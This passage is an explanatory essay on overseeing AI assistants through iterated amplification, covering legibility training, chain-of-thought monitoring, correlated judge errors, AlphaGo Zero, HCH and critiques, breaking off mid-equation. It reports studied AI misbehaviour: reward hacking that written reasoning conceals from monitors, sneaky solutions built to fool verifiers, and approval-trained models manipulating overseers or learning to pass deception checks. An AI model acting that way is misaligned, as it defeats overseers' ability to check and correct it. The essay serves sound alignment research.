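In response, Dai proposed that the overseer ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve a mistake, but she would also make mistakes when acting alone. Christiano thought the two cases differ because someone who works out a sophisticated decision normally understands why it should work. The exceptions are lucky guesses and very powerful searches, and he considered powerful searches dangerous because they can produce decisions without that understanding.

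Christiano added that an overseer sometimes expects an action to work only because similar actions have worked before. He thought that overseers who never reasoned this way would give up too much ability, but that those who did, even if they rated every action in advance, would face some of the same risks as overseers who reward results. Dai replied that people who act alone seem to run this risk too. For example, someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might keep using a defense that seemed to work but had only misled the detector.

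Christiano wanted an overseer who knows what the assistant knows. This requires less than understanding everything the assistant does, but he saw no easy way to achieve it. An assistant learns patterns from its training data that an overseer with access to the same data may not find. The resources needed to run the overseer are less of an obstacle. She can use ten times as many as the assistant if she rates well under a tenth of its actions.

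*Towards formalizing universality* describes a property called "ascription universality", which a question-answering system has if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If the overseer has this property and the assistant is a simpler computation, we should trust the overseer's judgement over both the assistant's and our own. So when the assistant chooses one plan over another because the overseer rated it higher, we should believe that it chose the better plan. Whether large groups of people can have this property is a question about amplification.

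### Whether capability costs legibility

A system can become harder to check as it gets better at a task. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

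To preserve legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained a solution-writing model, the prover, against a smaller model that checked solutions, the verifier. They wanted the verifier to accept the prover's correct solutions and reject any incorrect solution that a similar model could write. In each round, they first trained the verifier to predict which solutions were correct. They then trained the prover in two roles. The helpful role rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it. They trained the next verifier on both the new and old solutions.

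Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. But training for legibility made the model less accurate than it could have been, which Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The effects of training against a small verifier therefore seem to carry over to people, for both helpful and sneaky solutions.

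The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as a cause, but they also suspected that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

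Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, to get correct answers, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the same answer. The translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time. On test problems, the solver scored 57.0%, its translated solutions 56.9%, and a single model trained to do both jobs 22.3%. The single model's score may be unfairly low, because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test legibility on people, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and better structured.

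These results are encouraging for problems where a short proof can show that an answer is good, since a capable model's answer can stay correct while its proof gets easier to check. The translation doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer, so it might not reveal what the solver knew to an overseer. Both experiments also relied on an answer key to train the verifier, and a personal assistant's overseer rarely has one.

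### Chess engines for weaker partners

Legibility can also mean that a weaker player can carry on from where a stronger one stopped. Chess players often follow an engine's recommendation and then don't know what to do next. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that account for this. They paired each engine with an early version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. A coin flip before every move decided which of the two played it. The opposing team paired the same Maia with Leela, a far stronger engine modelled on AlphaZero.

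The best engine in this game looked two moves ahead, one by each side, and allowed for every possible result of the coin flips. It scored 66.5% against Leela's team but only 14% against Leela alone. On average, each of its moves reduced its chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But the average loss was 3.37 points for its partner's moves and 4.21 for those of Leela's partner. The engine played slightly weaker moves to reach positions that its partner could handle.

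Part of the gap arose because the engine also steered the game towards positions where the weak player on the other team would go wrong, which made that player's next move worse by an estimated 1.38 points. A model of weaker players' mistakes helped the engine both to support its teammate and to exploit its opponent. An assistant with a good model of its overseer's limits could likewise use it to make its work clearer to her or to mislead her.

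The adaptation was also specific to the partner. Hamade and colleagues tried their look-ahead engine with models of 23 individual players, though it planned using only a general model of players at a similar level. It clearly beat Leela's team in 18 cases, with a median score of 53.3%. When they replaced Maia with Stockfish, a conventional engine, weakened to the same playing strength, the engines built for Maia lost. All the partners were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

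### Written reasoning under reinforcement learning

An overseer can most easily see how a language model is thinking by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow this reasoning (legibility) and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer (coverage). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and coverage scores from 95.3% to 99.4%.

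Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to difficult questions, because a model that has to write out its reasoning to succeed can't leave much of it out. On easier questions, the model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Pachocki's report that OpenAI's newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning suggests that the range of questions that require it is shrinking. The scores also don't show whether the text reflects the model's internal process, or whether it would stay readable if a model were trying to mislead its monitor.

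*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) discusses which kinds of training might make written reasoning less informative. It also warns that new designs that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words would hide much of their reasoning, even if nothing in training encouraged concealment.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's written reasoning less readable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on tasks whose answers a program can check sometimes made the reasoning more informative to a monitor, though this depended strongly on the training data. When it did, the model's output probabilities became more concentrated and it attended more to the prompt, but its answers didn't depend more on the reasoning. A monitor may therefore get better at predicting answers from the reasoning even when the reasoning influences them no more than before.

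The outlook is worse when the reward is wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave three models tasks with clear instructions but rewarded something else. One task set a word limit, but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. Another asked for fair scores for two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the response from a Gemini model. The last asked for working code, but the reward favoured programs that passed some tests and failed others. By the end of training, the models did what the reward favoured instead of what the prompt asked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward.

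The written reasoning seldom revealed this. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases where the model had done the wrong thing. In the first task, answers could be three times the permitted length while the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Nobody had trained the models to hide the fault in their reasoning. They went on discussing what the prompt asked for, and what they had learned about the reward affected only their answers. Because the monitor didn't see those answers, it missed faults that a word count would have caught. But an overseer most needs the reasoning when she can't detect the fault by looking at the answer.

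Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the reward. They collected outputs with high and low rewards from throughout training and asked a language model to describe what the reward might favour. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model earn rewards, and added it to the prompt during training. The model's reasoning then often named the rewarded behaviour, as in "We need to produce buggy solution". A monitor's scores for detecting the problem rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The description may be more useful than the improved monitoring, since a developer who reads that her reward favours buggy code can correct the reward.

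### Reading internal activity

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to try to find out what information it holds, which would help an overseer when the written reasoning leaves something out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. He said these tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

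This is some progress on Christiano's requirement, because an overseer needs the facts that bear on an action rather than a full account of the network. The tools could also help with claims that have no short proof, by showing that the assistant had noticed a bad clause it didn't mention. If they show no sign of a bad clause, the overseer can conclude much less until she knows how often the translation misses things.

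### An overseer who makes the same mistakes

One way to find an overseer that understands the assistant is to use a similar AI system. But that overseer may miss the assistant's errors because it would have made them too.

To measure this, researchers have to separate shared errors from ordinary agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% by chance. A standard measure of similarity is

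k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these models agree on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probabilities models give each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from many others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of a much smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time, and those of Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After allowing for differences in accuracy, they still found correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65. Choosing a judge from another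 developer doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different developers can also be similar.

Differences between models also helped in training. When a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, probably because each had learned things the other hadn't. But among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or architecture.

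An overseer might hope to avoid shared errors by consulting several judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The paper's panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, and they chose the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better when every vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors.

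Stronger judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right response 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but with a correlation of 0.56, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges provided more independent evidence but did not always improve the verdict. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three alone. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

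Building a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automated judges. When a decision model was confident but wrong, the language models nearly always made the same error. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters had unstated conventions and sometimes disagreed with each other.

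In IDA, the overseer's helpers are copies of the current assistant, so they know what it knows but are likely to share its blind spots. If the copies always made the same errors, their error correlation ρ would be 1, and any number of them would judge no better than one. They may do better when they work on different parts of a problem or start from different information. But if they have all learned the same false belief, the person they are helping may be the only one who can notice it.

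## Amplification: how a person and many copies of an assistant train the next one

An overseer can do much more with the help of copies of an assistant than she could alone, though the copies may share the assistant's blind spots. IDA uses the work they do together to train the next assistant.

### The procedure

With H for the human overseer and A for the assistant, the whole method fits in three lines:

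```
A ← an untrained model
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

In Amplify(H, A), a person, H, works on a task, calling an assistant, A, as often as she finds useful and using aids such as written notes. Distill uses only narrow methods, such as cloning, to train a fast model to reproduce what H and the copies of A do slowly together.

A[0] is untrained and its answers are useless, so the overseer works alone in the first round, and training on her work is ordinary cloning. Suppose cloning works much better than it does today, so that A[1] reads requests, writes emails and plans meetings almost as well as she does. It has no ability she lacks, but it answers in seconds, and the developer can run many copies at once.

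In the second round, a client asks for a two-day visit by a team from abroad. The overseer asks one copy of A[1] to find out when everyone is free, another to suggest where to order lunch, and a third to check how much of the budget is left. The suggested restaurant is too far from the meeting room, so she asks a fourth copy for places nearby, and then writes the plan. It is about as good as one she would have made alone in a full day, but it takes her twenty minutes. The developer collects many requests with their finished plans and trains A[2] to produce the plan directly from the request.

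In the third round she has copies of A[2], each of which can plan a whole visit. When a client wants a conference for 300 people, she gives one copy the speakers' travel and another the programme, and works out how the pieces fit together herself. With only A[1] to help, she would have to split each of those jobs into many smaller questions. A[3] then learns to produce such a conference plan in one step.

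Training needs many examples, and with copies of A[2], H can produce far more examples of hard tasks for the same effort. A conference plan might take her a month by herself, but with the copies she can produce one in a day. A developer could in principle train directly on work H does alone, but collecting enough examples would take much longer.

IDA can produce an aligned assistant much more capable than any person only if at least three conditions hold. First, distillation must yield a model that behaves as the group would, without losing anything the group values or adding goals of its own. Second, amplification must keep a group of aligned members aligned. Third, at least some people must be able to keep improving by delegating, so that with enough helpers, memory and time they could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. This third condition assumes that general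 intelligence has a threshold above which a person lacks only time and help. Each round must also gain more from amplification than it loses in distillation, or progress stops.

The finished assistant is a single trained model, so running it should cost about as much as running any other model of its size. Training costs more, but the extra cost can be modest if the developer seldom needs the group's judgement. For example, if one judgement from the group costs as much as 1,000 runs of the assistant, and training needs one judgement for every 10,000 runs, the group adds 10% to the cost of those runs.

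### AlphaGo Zero and the missing score

IDA resembles the way a computer program learned Go on its own. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this program, AlphaGo Zero. Its single neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of who will win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. Each simulation favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average evaluations of the moves that led there. After all the simulations, the program picks a move according to how often they chose it. These moves are usually much stronger than those the network would pick without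 searching, so the search amplifies the network. Distillation trains the network to predict the search's choices directly, which makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, so this gap of more than 2,000 points shows that the network had learned only part of what the search could do. But even without search, it was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

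Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy expert human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes the same kind of loop for the board game Hex and calls it Expert Iteration, with the tree search as a slow expert and the network as its fast apprentice.

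The difference from IDA is visible in AlphaGo Zero's loss. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the actual result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a. The sum is the loss used in cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. The squared term ties the network to the rules of Go, which produce a winner even when both players move at random. IDA has no such term, and its goal is specified only by how the overseer splits up tasks and combines the answers. IDA therefore cannot do without the human, whereas DeepMind (2017) presented freedom from the limits of human knowledge as a strength of AlphaGo Zero.

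Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay from October 2017. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly applies a procedure that improves its play. He argued that researchers could do the same with an assistant if they found a procedure that made it more capable while keeping it aligned. He thought that letting a well-meaning assistant think for longer might qualify, but did not think tree search would if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. In the discussion below the essay, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than IDA and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of his reason for running experiments.

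Go is also a poor guide to alignment. AlexMennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating what it is trying to do from how well it does it. An assistant's aims can get worse while it gets better at its work, and a single score like an Elo rating would not show the change in its aims.

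### HCH, the ideal limit

Suppose that distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever. The assistant would then answer every question exactly as H would if she could consult the assistant. Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to a person who can put questions to copies of herself, each of whom can put questions to further copies, without end. In the notation of the procedure, another round of amplification would change nothing:

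HCH = Amplify(H, HCH)

Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching this limit would take infinite training data, model size and training time.

After a finite number of rounds, it is easy to count the people whose work the assistant imitates. Suppose that H makes two calls to the last assistant each time, and let h(n) be the number of people that A[n] stands for. A[0] contributes nothing, so

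h(0) = 0 and h(n) = 1 + 2h(n − 1), which gives h(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

A[1] stands for one person, A[2] for three, A[3] for seven, and A[10] for 1,023. With ten calls per round instead of two, A[10] would stand for more than 1.1 billion people.

In the tenth round, one person makes two calls to A[9], and A[10] learns to produce her answer using roughly as much compute as A[1]. The developer never hires the 1,023 people in the formula or simulates them one by one. The formula therefore describes what a perfect imitation would reproduce, and a real model has to fit the work of all those people into one pass.

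Christiano also proposed HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, meaning what she would conclude if she could get unlimited help from herself. The result depends on who she is, how long each copy may think, and how the copies communicate. In the basic version, a copy answers once and disappears, while in "strong HCH" a person can return to the same copy and continue the conversation. This makes the tree more powerful, but it may leave the person with little to do. If a copy of A[9] reasons better than she does, she might keep asking it to think more, and the method would no longer depend on dividing up the problem.

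### How the scheme addresses both dangers

IDA is meant to close the capability gap by strengthening the overseer before each round. H and copies of A[n] together oversee A[n+1]. H can always pass a question to one copy and repeat its answer, so the group should be at least as capable as A[n]. A[n+1] learns to imitate the group, so it should not be more capable than the group. Hubinger points out, however, that a model could become stronger than the group by finding a more compact way to do what the group does. Training will be too expensive unless the model finds some such shortcut.

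The scheme addresses opacity by building each overseer from parts that people already have reason to trust. H knows how she reasons, and A[1] is a copy of her. A[2] is a copy of a small group, and she could read every message within that group. If A[3] proposes a plan she can't follow, she can have copies of A[2] check and explain its parts, though they may lack things that A[3] has learned since.

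The case for trusting the final assistant is structured like a proof by induction. The base case is that H is trustworthy. The inductive step is that if A[n] is trustworthy, then so is H working with copies of A[n], and so is a model that faithfully imitates that group. Either part of the inductive step could fail, since a group may reach conclusions that none of its members would accept, and training may pass on errors or add new ones.

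### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether the loop can learn anything without an external score. They trained a single assistant continuously, rather than a series of separate ones, and H always consulted a recent version of it.

Four processes ran in parallel. The first drew questions at random, had H answer them with A's help, and recorded every subquestion and final answer. The second trained another model, H′, to predict H's decisions from these records. The third drew many more questions and had H′ answer them in H's place, again with help from A. The fourth trained A to give those answers directly.

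H′ saves most of H's time. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, not how to solve whole problems, so it should need much less data than A. It needs new records of H's work throughout training, because A's replies keep changing and H's responses change with them.

The five tasks came from computer science, and in each one A received a large set of facts and questions about them. H never saw the whole set, but it could look up one fact at a time, and each lookup returned the correct answer. In all five, H was a short program that Christiano and colleagues had written by hand, not a person.

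| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k reshuffles? | Do half the reshuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
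| Union find | What label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

The permutation task can be followed by hand. Eight people sit in numbered seats, and at every signal they move by a fixed rule: 1→3, 2→7, 3→5, 4→8, 5→2, 6→1, 7→4 and 8→6. Writing σ for the rule, where is the person from seat 1 after five signals? H splits such questions using two identities:

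σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Five is 2 × 2 + 1, so H asks A where seat 1 leads after two signals. A answers 5. H then asks where seat 5 leads after two signals, and A answers 7. Finally, H looks up a single move from seat 7 and gets 4. The original question and the answer, 4, go into A's training data.

At first A answers at random, but H can work out two or three signals by looking up single moves. Once A has learned those answers, H can use them to work out four to seven signals, then eight to 15 once A has learned those, and so on up to 63. With a well-trained A, H can work out 63 signals from one look-up and two of A's answers, each about 31 signals, instead of the 63 look-ups it would take to split every question down to single moves.

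Mistakes can build up. If A is right about 31 signals 99% of the time and its errors are independent, both answers H gets will be right only 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that H′ with A's help was slightly less accurate at each new level than A was at the level below, and that A was always slightly less accurate than the group it was imitating. They began with permutations of eight items and raised the size, up to 64, each time A could predict its training answers with at least 85% accuracy.

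When H splits a question, some of the sub-questions can be as hard as the original. To find the first step on a shortest path, H asks A the same question and also picks a second candidate, either by asking again or by taking a random neighbouring point. H then uses A's estimates of distance to choose between the two. A can learn from the result even if it is only slightly better than A's own answer.

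A learned all five tasks almost as well as a model trained on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries. These numbers measure different things, because A also trained on a huge number of examples, which the system generated itself. Generating them roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer took between three and ten calls to both H′ and A, and the system trained on each answer about ten times, so generating an answer took about as much computation as learning from it.

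The trained assistant answers questions without splitting them. It may have learned shortcuts that treat each question as a whole, which make it fast but prevent an overseer from checking its work by following H's steps.

Without labels, A could have kept learning from its own wrong answers, so its success on all five tasks is evidence that the loop can be stable. But the look-ups were exact and H made no mistakes, which kept the training tied to the facts. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The questions in the experiments also came from a distribution that already included every subquestion H would ask. The developer of a personal assistant would have to make sure that training covers small questions, such as which restaurants near the office can seat twelve, as well as the large ones that clients ask.

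### What the human would have to do

OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, states two assumptions about people. A person who can't do a whole task can still identify smaller parts of it, and she can do very small instances of it herself. For example, she might split the job of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, considering attacks on the routers and considering how the two could combine. A very small instance would be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI hadn't yet used human participants but planned to.

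Christiano and colleagues worked through a harder, hypothetical case: choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Imitating people's snap judgements would give poor answers, and learning from results would take about ten years per data point. H could instead ask separate copies of A to compare costs, look for risks, and estimate how well each design would serve different groups of passengers. Each of those questions can be split further, for instance into questions about maintenance costs and the disruption caused by construction. To combine the answers, H has to make value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and A should learn these along with the facts.

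They argued that coordinating copies is easier than running a human organisation. The copies have no careers or rival departments to protect, and they can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. The group can also be very inefficient, because A can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. These are good reasons to expect some improvement in a single round, but weaker reasons to expect it to continue through many rounds, since a task may contain a step that nobody knows how to divide.

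### Imitation or approval

An amplified overseer can train A by cloning or by approval. For a question Q:

- Imitative amplification: minimise the distance between A's answer to Q and the answer from Amplify(H, A).
- Approval-based amplification: maximise the score that Amplify(H, A) gives to A's answer.

Suppose a client asks whether to renew an office lease, and H and her helpers would write a cautious two-page comparison. The imitative assistant learns to write that comparison, while the approval-trained assistant learns to write whatever H would rate highest, which could be a better analysis than hers or one with a persuasive error that she misses.

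Hubinger thought the case for safety was stronger for imitation than for approval-based training, because we know that perfect imitation would lead to HCH. HCH contains only people, and a developer can choose them and tell them how to work. In perfect approval-based training, the newest model tries to please a person who relies on advice from an older model, which itself tried to please a person advised by a still older one. Any of these models might have learned to exploit human judgement, so he considered it hard to guarantee anything about the whole system. Rewarding approval also gives a model a reason to hide facts from H, which could make the model harder to inspect.

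The opposing argument is that the people in HCH may reintroduce the same problem. If H needs a persuasive speech and can't write one, she might tell her helpers to search a vast number of possible texts and return the one they rate highest. The group would be optimizing for approval, even though every member was a faithful copy of a person. A developer could forbid such searches, and forbid members to carry out programs they don't understand, but the restricted group might be too weak for hard problems. A tree of people who may only do arithmetic is safe but of little use, so a claim that HCH is safe is informative only if it also specifies what HCH can do.

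Approval can have restrictions too. Automatic checks could discard any answer outside a known safe range, and a sceptical H could reject whatever she didn't understand, though this would make A less capable, as Christiano told Dai. H could also write her own answer first and score A's by how close it comes. Hubinger noted that this would make HCH the limit again. But H still has to read A's answer to score it, and a persuasive answer may change her mind about what counts as close.

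Training on approval still has an advantage over imitation in ability. Christiano guessed in 2016 that a learner trained on approval could probably match the full ability of its learning algorithm, while one trained on imitation probably could not. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their 2018 paper, but they expected many important applications to involve learning a reward function from the amplified overseer and training the assistant to maximise it. If so, counting the people in the tree no longer gives much reassurance, because A[10] might do things that none of the 1,023 people would do.

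Training on approval can also create a feedback loop. If H consults the current A while scoring A's answers, A could advise her to score its manipulative answers highly, and those scores would reward A for giving the same advice again. She can weaken the loop by sometimes judging alone or consulting an older version of A.

Training a model to imitate doesn't guarantee that it will imitate faithfully, so Hubinger combined both methods with checks on the model itself. In one version, H and copies of the earlier model use interpretability tools to look for deception each time the training target changes. In another, they estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe, and the model is also trained to lower that estimate. This could prevent deception from developing, but the model might instead learn to pass the check. Hubinger also described how an imitator that tried to reduce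 its future losses could give H simpler and less useful answers to make her easier to predict.

The evidence favours imitation where a person can split up a problem without searching for whatever sounds best. Nobody knows how many valuable tasks can be split up this way. Hubinger himself doubted that imitation would be competitive for fine motor control, and wasn't sure that trees of people could reproduce flashes of insight.

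Recursive reward modelling, a related proposal from 2018, uses AI help mainly for evaluation. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems. For instance, an assistant that summarises contracts well could help a person judge another assistant that negotiates them. The trained system maximises a reward, so the method shares many of the risks of approval-based amplification.

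### What developers have built since

In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* listed iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among techniques that researchers had proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still treats them as candidates for training AI systems on work that is hard to judge, or for checking whether training on easier work has carried over to it. Researchers have made more progress with parts of the scheme.

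*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites an experiment that tested whether splitting a task helps people oversee AI. Delegating subtasks improved judgements on factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious warning for IDA, since its overseer most needs to notice deception.

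Other researchers have kept the human but changed what she does. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), inspired partly by the 2018 paper, describes a system that divides a large project into a tree of small decisions. The user only picks or ranks options, and the system applies her preferences to later branches, so she can steer a project that she couldn't specify in full. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision among experts in different fields, each of whom only has to rule out answers that are wrong by the standards of her own field.

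Recursive language models do something close to amplification, but without a human. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model can write a plan that divides a problem into questions and records which ones depend on others. It then sends all the questions that are ready to helpers at the same time. Each helper sees only its own question and any earlier answers it needs. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal definition, in which a call pauses the current text and opens a new one containing only the subquestion. When the helper finishes, only its answer returns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how to train models that work this way.

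The practical gain is largest for long documents. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that a recursive language model still performed well on a test with a million tokens of text, where models that read everything in one pass did much worse. This supports the claim that copies of a model can achieve more together than one copy can. But the model itself decides how to divide the work, so the division doesn't reflect a person's judgement as it would in IDA.

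The company Deep Cogito has used the name IDA for the full loop. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The amplification step gives the model more computation, through methods such as reasoning in writing, checking answers and sampling several responses. The distillation step trains the model to reach the improved answers more directly. The company reported that its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed a Llama model of the same size on most standard tests.

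Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to 671 billion parameters. The company also trained the largest model on its reasoning steps, and the model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1 with 60% shorter reasoning. The company put the cost of all eight of its models at under $3.5 million, which excludes the cost of the models it started from. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* pointed out that the next release, in November 2025, was a retrained DeepSeek model.

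Deep Cogito calls IDA an alignment strategy, but no person coordinates the copies in the loop it describes, and its published results are about ability. They suggest that a language model can learn some of what it gains from thinking longer, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned some of what its search found. *SAGE-32B* (2026) is further from the original idea. Its "Distillation and Amplification" method trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model, so the teacher doesn't improve as the student does.

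*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) returns to an external check by training each generation of a small Qwen model on plans from earlier generations that had passed validation. By the fifth generation, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems as the original in every domain tested, and it found much longer plans. The simple plans from early generations served as building blocks for later ones, as short permutations did in 2018. Choosing which plans to keep acts as a hidden reward, and according to the paper, this reward could conflict with a model's safety training.

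## Whether a group of limited helpers keeps its members' understanding and values

The inductive argument for IDA depends on a group of aligned members being aligned itself. Yudkowsky criticized this step in the 2018 exchange that MIRI published. He pointed out that a system made of well-meaning parts is not always well-meaning, so IDA needs some further assumption. He did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

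### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, because nothing in it does. Yudkowsky thought the room could understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't. But in that case the person doesn't influence what the room writes, so if the room orders dinner, the order won't reflect the person's taste in food.

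IDA might have the same problem. In an earlier conversation, Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of others like them, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and reported that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps fair. Yudkowsky objected that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. If kind people each carry out one step of a computer program without knowing what it does, their kindness has no effect on the program. Letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they can't tell which changes would do good.

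### The one-day workers

Yudkowsky also thought such a group could not invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. In his example, the workers are copies of one agent that knows only arithmetic, is bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and stops for good when the day ends.

Ordinary training works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves the weights downhill. A better step also allows for curvature, meaning how the gradient itself changes along the way. The curvature fills a table called the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. If H is this table and g is the gradient, the improved step d solves

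H d = −g

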